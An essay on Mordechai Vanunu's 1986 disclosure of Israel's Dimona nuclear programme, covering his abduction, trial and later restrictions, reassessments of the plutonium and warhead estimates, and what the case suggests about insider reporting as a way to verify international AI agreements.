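# Mordechai Vanunu's 1986 Dimona disclosure as a precedent for insider revelation

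## What Vanunu disclosed and what happened to him

Mordechai Vanunu, an Israeli former nuclear technician born in Morocco in 1952, told the *Sunday Times* of London in 1986 that Israel was secretly making nuclear weapons. He had worked for nearly nine years at Dimona, Israel's nuclear research centre in the Negev desert, and he gave the newspaper photographs from inside it and a detailed description of the work. Mossad, the Israeli foreign intelligence service, abducted him in Rome five days before the story ran. A Jerusalem court convicted him of treason and espionage in a closed trial and sentenced him to 18 years in prison, nearly all of which he served. The case bears on the arguments that insiders could expose breaches of an international agreement on artificial intelligence and that employees of AI companies need legal protection when they report dangers.

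### Dimona and nuclear ambiguity

France helped build the Dimona reactor under a 1956 agreement. When American officials first asked about the site, the Israeli government told them it was a textile factory, according to former US officials cited in the Los Angeles Times' *Europe Peace Group Voices 'Profound Shock' at Vanunu Spy Conviction*. The site is still active. The National's *Ageing reactor, six submarines and 50 missiles* (2026) reported that researchers in the United States had recently documented further construction there.

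A reactor turns part of its uranium fuel into plutonium, but chemists must separate the plutonium from the used fuel rods before anyone can make a bomb from it. At Dimona they did this in Machon 2, an underground plant where Vanunu worked. A little-used building above the plant hid it from satellites and from the American inspectors who came in the 1960s. *Revealed* (1986), the Sunday Times story based on Vanunu's testimony, described a factory that had produced warheads for 20 years using French equipment to extract plutonium. It also reported that in the previous six years Israel had added machinery to make parts for thermonuclear weapons, which use nuclear fusion and can destroy whole cities. Scientists consulted by the newspaper estimated that Israel had 100 to 200 weapons.

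Under its policy of nuclear ambiguity, Israel neither confirms nor denies that it has nuclear weapons. It usually promises not to be the first to "introduce" them into the region. The Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Peres* (1986) reports that Shimon Peres, then prime minister, repeated this promise to his cabinet on the day the story appeared. A government can make that promise while holding undeclared bombs if "introduce" means something like testing or announcing them.

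Gerald Steinberg, a political scientist at Bar-Ilan University, explains the logic of Israel's policy of not announcing its bomb in JCFA's *The Vanunu Myths and Israeli Deterrence Policy* (2004). Enemies who suspect a bomb will hold back from any attack that threatens Israel's survival, while an unannounced bomb is less likely to start a regional arms race and causes less friction with Washington. Peter Hounam, the reporter who brought the story to the *Sunday Times*, points out in Eurozine's *Mordechai Vanunu* that an open admission would also trigger the Symington Amendment, a US law against military aid to countries that acquire nuclear weapons illicitly. Because Israel never signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most states renounced nuclear weapons and accepted inspections, international inspectors had no right to enter Dimona.

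A policy of nuclear ambiguity can survive many rumours, and many were circulating by 1986. According to *Israel's nuclear ambiguity*, an analysis of the episode, Vanunu's information differed from these rumours because it came from an identifiable source.

### From Dimona to Sydney

Vanunu applied for a job at Dimona in 1976 and, after a training course, started as a technician and shift manager in February 1977. He signed a contract that forbade him to disclose sensitive material, and he promised not to visit any Arab or Communist country for five years after leaving.

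Vanunu's politics moved left around the time of the 1982 Lebanon War. He campaigned for the rights of Arab Israelis while studying at the university in Beersheba, and Dimona's security office noticed. Its staff questioned him three times in 1984, according to Xanthe Hall's *40 years later* (2026), an article for the anti-nuclear doctors' movement IPPNW. At one interview, they sternly warned him against unauthorised disclosure. He was still working in Machon 2 a year later.

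In early 1985 Dimona laid Vanunu off in a round of cuts, but his union won him the job back. He then smuggled in a camera. He told the *Sunday Times* that he took more than 60 photographs, while The Christian Science Monitor's *Bombs Beneath the Sand* gives the number as 57 and the Wisconsin Project's *Israel's Nuclear Weapon Capability* as almost 60.

Accounts of his departure also conflict. The *Sunday Times* reported that Dimona laid him off with 180 other workers. In *HCJ 5211/04*, a judgment of Israel's Supreme Court, Mazza (2004) wrote that Vanunu found his name on a list of planned layoffs and later resigned "of his own initiative". Most likely, he quit on 27 October 1985, and Dimona gave him $7,500 in severance pay and a reference letter that called his departure a layoff.

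Vanunu left Israel in January 1986 with two undeveloped films in his luggage. Ivan Fallon, who was acting editor of the *Sunday Times* that year and met him, says in *The Vanunu I knew was naive, confused, an easy target* that Vanunu had no idea what he would do with them. Mazza described a man who had resolved to publish and went looking for a journalist to help him. The facts of the journey fit Fallon's version rather better. Vanunu wandered through Thailand, Burma and Nepal, reached Sydney, took odd jobs and joined an Anglican church. He was painting its walls when he met Oscar Guerrero, a struggling Colombian freelance journalist, who coaxed the story out of him and told him that he owed it to the world.

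Guerrero then tried to sell the story. Australian news organisations and *Time*'s local correspondent turned him down, but the *Sunday Times* sent Hounam, who questioned Vanunu in Sydney for nearly two weeks. Guerrero had exaggerated the story until it was barely credible, and Vanunu corrected it. Hounam found Vanunu candid about what he knew and what he, as a technician, did not know.

According to Hounam, Vanunu might have accepted a handful of bombs as a last resort. But Machon 2 had begun to make tritium and lithium-6, and he concluded from this that Israel was working on hydrogen and neutron bombs. Neither the Israeli public nor the Knesset, the parliament, knew about this work, and he wanted them to debate it openly.

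### London and Rome

Israel knew about the leak before Vanunu arrived in Britain. Louis Toscano, an American journalist who wrote a book on the affair, reports that Guerrero approached an Israeli consulate in August 1986, hoping for a reward, and gave an intelligence officer Vanunu's name. On 7 September two men who said they were officers of Shin Bet, the domestic security service, visited Vanunu's brother Albert at his carpentry shop in Beersheba. They told him that Mordechai was in Australia, talking to a British newspaper.

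Another version, still only an allegation, is that Robert Maxwell, the owner of the *Sunday Mirror*, tipped off the Israelis after Guerrero took the story to that paper as well. Its best-known source is Ari Ben-Menashe, a self-described former Israeli intelligence officer, who made the claim in 1991. Fallon thought the *Mirror* probably ran its article at Israel's request, but added that he and his colleagues "were never sure". Amnesty International UK's *Mordechai Vanunu still imprisoned Israel* also treats the tip-off as an allegation but, unlike the other accounts, says that Vanunu himself approached the *Mirror*. The visit to Albert suggests that Maxwell, if he passed anything on, could have added at most where to find Vanunu.

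Vanunu reached London on 12 September. The *Sunday Times* moved him between addresses while its team and outside scientists examined his account, and he grew bored and then nervous as the weeks passed. The paper later pieced together what happened to him in a series of reports, which AYOUB reposted on a web forum in *Defiant Israeli whistleblower walks free after 18 years in jail*. According to these reports, the paper's reporters told the Israeli embassy on about 23 September what they intended to publish. The embassy would not comment on the evidence but confirmed that Vanunu had worked at Dimona. That confirmation was useful to the paper, but the reporters' approach also alerted Israel that publication was near.

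The next day Vanunu met a woman who said she was an American tourist named Cindy. She worked for Mossad. JTA's *Woman Who Lured Vanunu Named* reported that the *Sunday Times* eventually identified her as Cheryl Bentov. According to the newspaper's sources in Israel, Peres had ordered the head of Mossad that month to capture Vanunu without embarrassing Margaret Thatcher's government. Vanunu therefore had to leave Britain by his own choice, which was the reason for the trip to Italy.

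On 28 September the *Sunday Mirror* ran a story that ridiculed Guerrero's claims and printed a picture of him with Vanunu. Vanunu became frightened and began to doubt that the *Sunday Times* would ever publish. In *How I Escaped Mossad's Clutches*, Hounam recalls learning of Cindy on a Monday morning, evidently the 29th, and warning Vanunu that she might be an Israeli agent. Vanunu dismissed the idea and cancelled the dinner at which Hounam had hoped to meet her.

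On 30 September he checked out of his hotel and telephoned the paper, which told him the story would run on Sunday 5 October. He agreed to be back by Thursday 2 October. That afternoon he flew to Rome on a ticket in his own name. Cindy took him to a flat where Mossad agents overpowered and drugged him, and that night they carried him to a ship off La Spezia. He reached Israel on 7 October.

By the time he was seized, Vanunu had left his testimony, photographs and negatives with the *Sunday Times*, so seizing him could not take the evidence back. His disappearance nearly stopped publication anyway. On his website, in *Mordechai Vanunu*, Hounam describes the editorial conference on the morning of 4 October, at which department heads urged the editor, Andrew Neil, to delay the story or kill it. The paper had published the forged Hitler Diaries a few years earlier, and now its only witness had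 vanished. Fallon remembers the senior staff as about evenly split. Neil decided to print. Toscano's account suggests that stopping the article was no longer the aim of seizing Vanunu, because senior figures in the Israeli government had concluded that he had already said too much.

### Trial and imprisonment

Israel admitted on 9 November that it was holding him. Yitzhak Shamir, who had succeeded Peres as prime minister in October, maintained that Vanunu had left Britain "of his own volition". In December, on the way to court, Vanunu pressed his palm against the window of a police van to show a message he had written on it, saying that he "was hijacked in Rome" and giving the date and his flight number. Italy opened an inquiry, but in Hounam's judgment neither the Italian nor the British government did anything that mattered.

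The trial opened on 30 August 1987, closed to the press and public. The court convicted Vanunu of aiding the enemy in its war against Israel, collecting secret information with intent to harm the state's security, and passing on such information with the same intent. Each offence carried a maximum sentence of life imprisonment, according to JTA's *Court Convicts Vanunu of Treason, Espionage and Assisting Enemy*.

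On 27 March 1988 the judges sentenced him to 18 years, counted from 7 October 1986. Observers thought this lenient. JTA's *Vanunu Sentenced to 18 Years for Treason, Espionage* lists what counted in his favour: he had cooperated fully, had been in solitary confinement before and throughout the trial, and would probably face more of it. The judges did not count his motives in his favour, observing that people who break the law for ideological reasons are more dangerous than other criminals. On appeal his lawyer, Avigdor Feldman, argued that giving facts to a newspaper could not be espionage or treason, because Vanunu had passed nothing to an enemy. The Supreme Court rejected the appeal, as JTA's *High Court Rejects Vanunu's Appeal, Will Decide on Publishing Decision* reported, so under Israeli law a disclosure to the whole world could count as help to the enemy.

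Vanunu stayed in solitary confinement until March 1998, more than 11 years after his capture. Hounam writes that for the first two and a half years, Vanunu's cell had no natural light and a fluorescent tube burned day and night. No court had ordered the isolation; according to Hall, an Israeli member of parliament said the security services had. Amnesty International's *Israel* (2016) described the isolation as cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment.

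### Restrictions since 2004

Vanunu left prison on 21 April 2004. Officials had considered administrative detention, which would have held him without a new conviction. Mazza wrote that they thought it too severe after such a long sentence, while Amnesty International (2010) reported that the attorney general had found it illegal. Instead, the government issued two orders under emergency regulations from the 1940s, two days before his release. One barred him from leaving Israel for a year. The other lasted six months and put him under police supervision, requiring him to report any change of address. It also barred him from going within 500 metres of airports and border crossings, entering foreign embassies, communicating with foreigners or joining internet chatrooms. The authorities have renewed the restrictions ever since.

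Vanunu challenged the orders at once, and the Supreme Court upheld them in July 2004. The state argued that he still held secrets he had not given to the *Sunday Times* and would publish them if he could. Its best evidence was his own letters. In one from November 1998, he promised to "publish all the secrets and information I have" about Israel's nuclear weapons as soon as he was free. In another, he wrote about testifying to the international nuclear agency in Vienna. Frank Barnaby, the physicist who had questioned him for the paper in 1986, countered in a written opinion that the questioning had drawn out everything Vanunu knew.

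Uri Avnery, a former Knesset member writing in 2005 for the Israeli peace group Gush Shalom, doubted that the letters meant much, since a prisoner knows that censors read his mail and would hardly reveal a real plan to them. He conceded that Vanunu had drawn what officials called strikingly exact plans of the production process from memory, some 16 years after leaving Dimona. Vanunu plainly wanted to keep talking, and he remembered a great deal, but the judges relied on material that the public has not seen to decide whether any of it was still unpublished. Steinberg suggests that the names of Vanunu's former colleagues would not go out of date as details of the process do.

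The courts have also punished him for breaking the restrictions. He served three months in 2010 for speaking to foreigners and trying to attend Christmas Mass in Bethlehem. In 2015 he spent a week under house arrest after an interview with Israel's Channel 2, although the channel said the military censor had approved the broadcast.

On 3 December 2019 the Supreme Court rejected another petition from Vanunu, whose knowledge of Dimona was by then 34 years old. The justices held that he had sensitive information he had never revealed, that revealing it would endanger the state, and that he wanted to do so, according to The Irish Times' *Nuclear whistleblower Vanunu denied permission to leave Israel*. They judged it almost certain that he would publish if the restrictions ended, but urged the state to keep looking for ways to ease his conditions.

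Norway, Sweden and Ireland all denied Vanunu asylum, saying that they do not consider applications from people outside their territory. He cannot meet that condition because Israel will not let him leave. Government papers that came to light in 2008 showed that the Norwegian cabinet of the day had also refused him as a gesture of support for Israel. He married a Norwegian theologian in 2015, and two years later Norway offered to let him live with her in Oslo, but Israel refused to allow it.

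Hall reported in an article published on 29 September 2026, for the fortieth anniversary of the abduction, that Vanunu still could not leave the country or speak freely to foreigners. In his last known public message, from July 2024, Vanunu wrote that the authorities had renewed the restrictions for another year and that he would post again only when he was free. The account he used to post it no longer exists.

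### Traitor or whistleblower

Reuters reported in 2004 that most people in Israel despised Vanunu as a traitor (*Whistleblower Vanunu loses bid to leave Israel*, Dawn). Steinberg defends this view, arguing that Vanunu broke the terms of his employment, sold information to journalists, and tried to impose his private view of Israel's security on an elected government whose nuclear policy a large majority of Israelis supported. Steinberg adds that Vanunu drew the world's attention to the size and nature of an arsenal whose deterrent value depended on keeping such details secret. According to trial records reported by J. Weekly, Peres also argued that the publication had done harm, by spurring hostile countries to try to "even the balance".

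Parts of this are hard to reconcile. Steinberg also holds that Vanunu revealed few real secrets, if any, and that the abduction itself made his story more credible. If so, the damage came more from publicity than from the information, and the Israeli government created some of that publicity. The charge that Vanunu sold the story is at most half right. He had agreed terms with the *Sunday Times* for the book rights, but he never signed the contract, and the paper had not paid him when he disappeared.

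Steinberg also objects to calling Vanunu a whistleblower. He argues that a whistleblower exposes corruption or law-breaking so that the proper authorities can act, and that Vanunu never claimed his employer had broken any law. Israel could not violate the Non-Proliferation Treaty because it had not signed it. Some of Vanunu's defenders dispute this. *Vanunu*, a 1988 opinion article in The Christian Science Monitor, argued that the programme rested on false assurances to the United States and Norway. More of them reject Steinberg's definition. Richard Caseby, managing editor of the *Sunday Times* in 2004, called Vanunu a "genuine whistleblower" because he thought Israelis should know what their government was doing in their name. Hounam told the trial court that any step Vanunu took inside Israel would have led to his arrest.

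The disagreement over whether Vanunu was a whistleblower is mostly about whether a whistleblower must report something illegal, and whether it is proper to tell the public when the authorities are the ones keeping the secret. If the term covers any insider who reports a serious danger, to the public if necessary, then Vanunu was a whistleblower, even though he also broke Israeli law.

*Israel Should Allow Vanunu to Emigrate*, from the Federation of American Scientists, includes a 2015 letter to the Israeli government from Charles Ferguson, then the federation's president, and Frank von Hippel of Princeton. They granted that Vanunu had violated the law but called it unjust to punish him "over and over for the same crime" once he had served his sentence. Amnesty International argues that the restrictions breach the international covenant that protects people from a second punishment for one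 offence. The state says they are preventive, not punitive. Avnery, who thought the real motive was revenge by security officials whom Vanunu had embarrassed, heard the attorney general's representative defend the state's position before a Knesset committee in 2005. Asked how long that position would hold, the official conceded that the same arguments would be just as valid in five or ten years.

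## How the evidence was checked, how accurate it was and what it changed

The *Sunday Times* had a single source, an unknown technician, and the freelancer who brought him forward had already exaggerated the technician's story. The newspaper had also been embarrassed by the forged Hitler Diaries only a few years earlier. Hounam writes that getting such a huge story wrong would have had severe consequences for his career, the newspaper and its editor. The newspaper therefore spent weeks looking for flaws in Vanunu's account before publishing it.

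### Checking Vanunu's account

The newspaper's investigations team questioned Vanunu for four weeks. Two nuclear researchers, Glaser and de Troullioud de Lanversin, later reanalysed the testimony in *Plutonium and Tritium Production in Israel's Dimona Reactor, 1964–2020* (2021). They describe transcripts that go through Machon 2 unit by unit, giving the purpose and operating figures of each. A hoaxer would have struggled to keep that much detail consistent for a month. The Israeli embassy confirmed that Vanunu had worked at Dimona, which ruled out the simplest kind of fraud but did not place him in the underground plant. His photographs, taken on two consecutive nights in September 1985, were better evidence that he had been there. They include pictures of a control room and mock-ups of bomb components.

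The newspaper then asked the physicist Frank Barnaby to interview Vanunu and look for scientific flaws in his story. Barnaby had worked at Aldermaston, the British weapons research establishment, and had recently retired as director of a Swedish peace research institute. He found the testimony "totally convincing" and said Vanunu knew the techniques as someone who had worked on them would. Barnaby also said that the flow rates Vanunu quoted confirmed how much plutonium the plant was making. This second point is weaker because the flow rates also came from Vanunu, so they could only show that his account was internally consistent.

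Theodore Taylor, who had designed American bombs and later headed the Pentagon's weapons test programme, studied the photographs and a transcript near Washington in the week before publication. His review did not require the presence of Vanunu, who disappeared that week. Taylor concluded that Israel had been a fully fledged nuclear weapons state for at least a decade, with a programme considerably more advanced than any earlier report had indicated. Other scientists agreed but would not let the newspaper name them because they held sensitive jobs in Britain's nuclear industry.

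Better corroboration came a week after the story ran. Francis Perrin, France's high commissioner for atomic energy from 1951 to 1970, told the *Sunday Times* that France had built the underground plutonium plant as well as the reactor, and had lied about the extent of its help. MERIP, a Middle East research group, reported the admission. Perrin knew about the project independently of Vanunu. He could confirm the plant and its purpose, but not what it was producing in 1985.

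Israel's abduction of Vanunu and the treason charge against him also made people believe his story. According to *Israel's nuclear ambiguity*, the speed with which Israel seized him and brought him back to stand trial indicates how seriously the government took his account. But the effect came late, because his disappearance at first made the newspaper hesitate and Israel did not admit holding him until five weeks after publication. The seizure is also weak evidence that his figures were accurate, since Israel would have had the same reason to silence a man who described the plant correctly but misjudged its output by half.

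### How much plutonium

The front-page story contained three figures that later writers repeated for decades. It reported that Dimona was producing 40 kg of plutonium a year, enough for 10 bombs; that the reactor, which France had built to run at 26 megawatts (MW) of heat, was "probably" running at 150 MW; and that Israel had assembled between 100 and 200 weapons. These figures depend on one another, because a reactor's plutonium output rises with its power, and the amount of plutonium limits the number of weapons.

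Glaser, at Princeton, and de Troullioud de Lanversin, at Stanford, tested the figures by combining the transcripts with a computer simulation of the reactor. Their starting point is a stage of the process that Vanunu called Unit 14. By then the workers have dissolved the used fuel, and each litre of the solution holds 450 grams of uranium and 170 to 180 milligrams of plutonium. Vanunu gave a standard flow of 20.9 litres an hour. The plant ran around the clock but closed for maintenance from July to October, which leaves 242 working days. So:

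0.175 g/l × 20.9 l/h × 24 h/day × 242 days/year ≈ 21.2 kg of plutonium a year

Another part of the same testimony gives nearly double. At the end of the process Machon 2 cast the plutonium into metal lumps called buttons. Vanunu said that it made nine a week, each weighing 130 grams, and 242 days is 34.6 weeks:

9 × 130 g × 34.6 weeks ≈ 40 kg a year

That is the figure the *Sunday Times* printed.

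Ten years earlier Glaser had worked through a reading of the testimony that comes close to the higher figure. Glaser and Miller (2011), in *Estimating Plutonium Production at Israel’s Dimona Reactor*, took the average flow through Unit 14 as 35 litres an hour and got about 36 kg a year. If a tenth of the metal ended up as scrap during machining, and the plant recast it, then 36 kg of new plutonium would turn into 40 kg of buttons. The reactor would have needed about 140 MW, close to the published 150. It is a tidy reading, but Glaser and Miller treated 140 MW only as a hypothetical maximum and acknowledged that doubts about so large an upgrade persisted. (They also noticed that the transcripts contain a slip, working out the button rate as 32 kg when it should be 40.)

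Much of the gap between 21 and 36 kg comes from one line in the transcripts, which gives the flow as "at 150/175 per cent of standard production — 20.9 litres/hour". If 20.9 is the standard rate, then 150 to 175 per cent of it is 31 to 37 litres an hour, a range that includes the 35 used in the 2011 calculation. The 2021 calculation uses the standard rate for the whole year and treats the higher flows as exceptional. Vanunu's words fit either reading, so the choice between them has to be based on what the reactor could physically do.

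The lower estimate of 20 kg of plutonium a year is better supported than the estimate of 40 kg. The solution in Unit 14 contained 0.39 grams of plutonium per kilogram of uranium, so producing 20 kg a year would require 51.3 tonnes of uranium fuel. Vanunu said that fuel stayed in the reactor for three months, which suggests three loads a year of about 17.1 tonnes each. American scientists who visited in 1961 had recorded a design with fuel rods 3.56 cm thick, which would hold only about 8.5 tonnes. But Vanunu described rods two inches (5.1 cm) thick, and rods of about that size hold almost exactly twice as much uranium in the same vessel. His description of the rods and his figures for the solution came from different parts of the process, and both are consistent with 20 kg a year. Producing 40 kg would require loads of about 34 tonnes. Glaser and de Troullioud de Lanversin consider the uranium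 load and the power needed for that rate impractical, given the original design.

The reactor's power follows from the same figures. In the simulation, fuel reaches the right plutonium concentration after each tonne has released about 454 megawatt-days of heat. Bringing 51.3 tonnes of fuel to that point over an assumed 270 days of full operation requires 86 MW. Part of that power went into making tritium, a form of hydrogen that boosts the yield of a bomb. Operators made it by putting lithium rods in the reactor, where the lithium absorbs neutrons. To compensate, the fuel has to be richer in uranium-235, the isotope that sustains the reaction, and richer fuel yields less plutonium for each unit of heat. Without the lithium, 71 MW would have produced the same 20 kg of plutonium.

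Glaser and de Troullioud de Lanversin suggest that some of the buttons contained old plutonium. Israel was improving its weapon designs at the time and may have melted down earlier cores to make new ones, and a technician counting buttons would not have known the difference. This would require recycling about 20 kg a year, or half of all the buttons. Still, their model estimates that Israel had made 190 kg by the end of 1976, enough to sustain that pace for about as long as Vanunu worked there. Recycled metal does not obviously explain the high flow rates in Unit 14. A backlog of fuel might, but Glaser and Miller had already pointed out that a temporary surge cannot fully account for eight years of high flow rates.

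The model simulates neutrons but not heat, so it does not show that Israel could have cooled an 86 MW reactor with the thicker rods. Satellite images from 1971 and 2021 show the same cooling towers, and Glaser and de Troullioud de Lanversin assume that Israel upgraded the equipment inside them or found another way to cool the reactor. They do not know whether the Americans in 1961 measured anything or wrote down what their hosts told them. Israel would also have needed a source for the 1.5 per cent enriched fuel used in the simulation.

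A more sceptical estimate of the reactor's power gives much the same plutonium output. In *Israel's Military Plutonium Inventory*, Albright (2015) assumes a maximum power of 70 MW, partly because a US official had told him that government specialists thought it had probably not gone higher. He multiplies the power by the days of operation, the share of full capacity (which he assumes is 60 to 80 per cent) and just under a gram of plutonium per megawatt-day. For a 70 MW reactor, the result is 15 to 20 kg a year.

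| Estimate | Reactor power in Vanunu's time | New plutonium per year |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday Times | probably 150 MW | 40 kg |
| Glaser and Miller | at most 140 MW | up to 36 kg |
| Albright | at most 70 MW | 15–20 kg, from his formula |
| Glaser and de Troullioud de Lanversin | 86 MW | 20 kg |

The newspaper's production figure was probably about double the true one, but the observations behind it were mostly sound. Glaser and de Troullioud de Lanversin report broad agreement today that Vanunu's information about Dimona between 1977 and 1985 was genuine and consistent.

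### How many weapons

In the 2021 reconstruction, the reactor made 70 kg of plutonium from 1964 to 1970, 120 kg from 1971 to 1976 and 200 kg from 1977 to 1986, a total of 390 kg. Glaser and de Troullioud de Lanversin do not convert that total into weapons, but it would be enough for 78 at 5 kg each or about 98 at 4 kg each. To build 200, Israel would have had to use an average of less than 2 kg per weapon. The bottom of the published range was therefore roughly what the plutonium could have supported if Israel had used all of it, and the top was probably more than it could have supported.

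Israel very likely did not turn all of its plutonium into warheads. Kristensen and Norris (2014), in *Israel's Nuclear Weapons, 2014*, argue that a nuclear state keeps some plutonium in reserve and has little reason to build more warheads than its missiles and aircraft can carry. They trace the popular figure of 100 to 200 warheads to a technical assessment, published with the 1986 story, that estimated Israel had enough plutonium for that many. They write that in public debate this quickly became a claim that Israel had the warheads. But that claim was already on the front page of the *Sunday Times*, which reported that its scientists calculated that Israel had "assembled" them.

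Hans Kristensen and Mackenzie Knight-Boyle of the Federation of American Scientists published the newest estimate, about 90 warheads, in November 2026 (summarised in Israel National News' *Study*, 2026). They cite an estimate that Israel had 800 to 1,000 kg of plutonium by early 2025, in theory enough for 160 to 250 warheads. They kept their 2021 figure, reasoning that one cannot tell from a country's plutonium stock how many warheads it has built. Albright used similar reasoning but estimated 115 warheads for the end of 2014. If Israel has about 90 warheads after running the reactor for four more decades, it is hard to believe that it had 200 in 1986, unless it has since dismantled many of them.

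Israel probably keeps the Dimona reactor running to make tritium, half of which decays every 12.3 years. Glaser and de Troullioud de Lanversin calculate that the reactor could make 50 to 60 grams a year, about enough to replace the losses in a hundred advanced weapons. If tritium is the reason, much of the plutonium made since the late 1980s may be a by-product.

### What Vanunu saw and what he did not

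Vanunu's account is most reliable when it describes the inside of Machon 2. He described six underground levels where workers separated plutonium, turned it into metal and shaped it into weapon parts. He gave concentrations, flow rates and work schedules. He also described a pilot plant, built in 1977, that enriched lithium for making tritium and for use as fusion fuel in thermonuclear weapons.

Vanunu never saw a finished bomb. Albright notes that he did not claim to have seen one, or to know what the components he saw were for, though he did say that they left under heavy guard for a facility in Haifa. At most he can have known that the plant had made parts for scores of warheads, although Hounam writes in Eurozine that he "knew that scores of warheads had been fabricated". It is reasonable to infer that the parts were assembled into warheads, but Vanunu did not witness it. The conclusion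 that Israel had thermonuclear weapons ready for use is also an inference. The newspaper said only that Israel had "almost certainly" begun making thermonuclear weapons.

His account of uranium enrichment is weaker still. He said that Dimona began enriching uranium with centrifuges and lasers between 1979 and 1981, but he had no access to the areas where this supposedly happened and could give no details. Some circumstantial evidence supports him. Gernot Zippe, a pioneer of the centrifuge, recalled Israeli scientists and security agents asking him about equipment suppliers in the mid-1960s, and Israel openly did research on laser enrichment. No public evidence shows that a production plant ever ran. Whether one did also matters for the plutonium estimates, because the 2021 model depends on enriched fuel. A small plant at Dimona could have supplied it, but so could the uranium that Israel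 allegedly obtained from a fuel company in Pennsylvania in the 1960s.

The 150 MW figure was also an inference. Glaser and Miller trace it to a statement Barnaby attributed to Vanunu, that engineers had raised the reactor's power "presumably to about 150 MWt" before Vanunu arrived. Vanunu worked in the separation plant. Hounam says the newspaper's side calculated the count of 100 to 200 weapons.

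### What the disclosure changed

Few people learned from Vanunu that Israel had the bomb. In a poll about ten years earlier, 62 per cent of Israelis were convinced that it did and only 4 per cent believed that it did not, according to MERIP. His disclosure instead raised public estimates of the arsenal's size. CIA analysts had reportedly told a congressional committee in 1981 that Israel had 10 to 20 weapons. In 1985 Leonard Spector, a proliferation expert at the Carnegie Endowment, put the arsenal at 20 to 25 bombs, growing by one or two a year. After the *Sunday Times* story the standard public figure was 100 to 200, and Spector now thought that Israel had "a whole strategic system in place". The older estimates had underestimated Israel's capacity, since 25 bombs at 5 kg each would have used only about a third of the plutonium in the 2021 reconstruction. The new estimates were too high,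 and they lasted. Kristensen told The Washington Times (2016) that he put the arsenal at under one hundred, and the newspaper reported that the common figure of 200 probably came from a decades-old assessment.

Israel's official position did not change. The 1986 exposure damaged Israel's secrecy, and NewsNation's *As it attacks Iran’s nuclear program, Israel maintains ambiguity about its own* calls it a major setback for the policy of nuclear ambiguity, but that policy had never depended on keeping outsiders ignorant. American records that Kristensen and Norris cite show Yitzhak Rabin, then ambassador in Washington, agreeing in 1968 that an untested and unadvertised device was not a nuclear weapon in Israel's sense. In 1969 President Nixon and Prime Minister Golda Meir reached a tacit understanding that the United States would stop pressing Israel to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty as long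 as Israel neither tested a weapon nor acknowledged having one. The publication of Vanunu's photographs in a London newspaper did not break that bargain, because Israel itself had still not acknowledged having a weapon. In 2011 Benjamin Netanyahu was still saying that Israel would not be the first to introduce nuclear weapons.

The reactor also stayed closed to inspectors. Experts cited in The Irish Times' *Israel-Iran conflict* (2025) said that the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear watchdog, appeared never to have visited Dimona and had no agreement that would let it monitor the site. The American inspectors of the 1960s concluded that the work was peaceful, and there is no public evidence that they have returned. The Jerusalem Post's *Israel's nuclear arsenal in focus amid questions over Dimona construction* reports that 30 Democratic members of Congress asked the US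 secretary of state in May 2026 for more openness about Israel's programme. Their stated reason was the recent war against Iran, so the request probably can't be credited to Vanunu's disclosure 40 years earlier.

Vanunu wanted a debate inside Israel, but a few months after his disclosure was published, *Israel's nuclear ambiguity* found that there had never been serious public questioning of the programme, under seven prime ministers. That was too early to rule out a slower effect on Israeli opinion.

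His punishment seems to have had a clearer effect on other insiders. Kristensen and Korda (2022) write that a "chilling effect" has left people with knowledge of the programme reluctant to talk. This reluctance shows in the technical record, where Glaser and de Troullioud de Lanversin had no new information about how the reactor has run since 1986. They estimated its output after that date using scenarios, and in some of these they halved plutonium production, a reduction they call arbitrary.

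## Insider disclosure as a way to verify AI agreements

An international agreement on AI would need some way to verify whether each party is keeping it. Satellites can miss a hidden site, and inspectors can only examine places they can enter. But a large secret project needs many people, and any of them may reveal it. Several proposals for AI agreements therefore rely partly on insiders. The Dimona case seems to support these proposals, since a technician exposed a plant that visiting American scientists had failed to find.

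### The American visits to Dimona

American scientists visited Dimona repeatedly between 1961 and 1969. They came by arrangement between two friendly governments and had no treaty right to search the site, so they saw what their hosts chose to show them. None of them found Machon 2, and they concluded that the work was peaceful.

The earliest visitors had little to find. In Glaser and de Troullioud de Lanversin's reconstruction, the reactor began making plutonium in 1964, so a visitor in 1961 could at most have found the plant under construction. The later visitors' failure is harder to excuse. If the *Sunday Times* was right that Israel had been making warheads for 20 years by 1986, production started in about 1966, while the Americans were still visiting.

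Inspectors with treaty rights have made similar mistakes. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) found that the International Atomic Energy Agency's older inspection system was designed around the sites that governments declared and repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. Iraq nearly developed a bomb despite inspections. Governments then strengthened the system, but the agency still relies on tips from national intelligence services to learn where else to look.

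### Societal verification

Societal verification means relying on citizens and employees, as well as official inspectors, to report breaches. According to *Societal Verification of Nuclear Disarmament in the 21st Century* (2023), a report on a Princeton workshop, the physicist Leo Szilard set out the idea in 1946, before it had that name. Interest lasted into the 1960s, then faded because of the arrival of spy satellites and American worries about spying.

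Some early versions were bold. Grenville Clark and Louis Sohn's plan for world disarmament would have required anyone who knew of a violation to report it to a United Nations inspection service. Informants would have received rewards and asylum, and no country could have punished them. Lewis Bohn, who had written on the subject for the RAND Corporation, wanted every party to make it a crime to hide a violation from the inspectors. Szilard suggested a tax-free reward of a million dollars, paid by the accused government and returned if the information proved false.

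Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist who had left the wartime atomic bomb project once it was clear that Germany could not build a bomb, revived these ideas after the Cold War and gave them their name. *Societal Verification* (Rotblat 1993) considers a world that has abolished nuclear weapons. Rotblat argued that inspection that is 90 to 95 per cent effective is good enough for other weapons, but that in a disarmed world a government that kept even a few bombs could blackmail the rest. He thought insiders could reveal what inspectors missed, because hiding an arsenal takes many people with specialised skills. He wanted the disarmament treaty to make reporting a legal right and duty in every member state, and he wanted scientists to set up watchdog groups that would notice when experts changed jobs or stopped publishing.

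Rotblat's evidence that people would report their own governments was a 1958 opinion poll in six countries. At least half of those interviewed in each country said they would report a secret attempt to make nuclear weapons. Across the whole survey, 84 per cent of scientists and engineers said so, compared with 69 per cent of everyone else. This is weak evidence, since respondents risked nothing by saying they would report, and all six countries were democracies. Rotblat thought that reporting could work even under a dictator who had signed the treaty, because the country would have international monitoring offices and a few genuine reports would be enough to start an investigation. He worried more about hoaxes, so he proposed ignoring anonymous reports, which would have made reporting considerably more dangerous.

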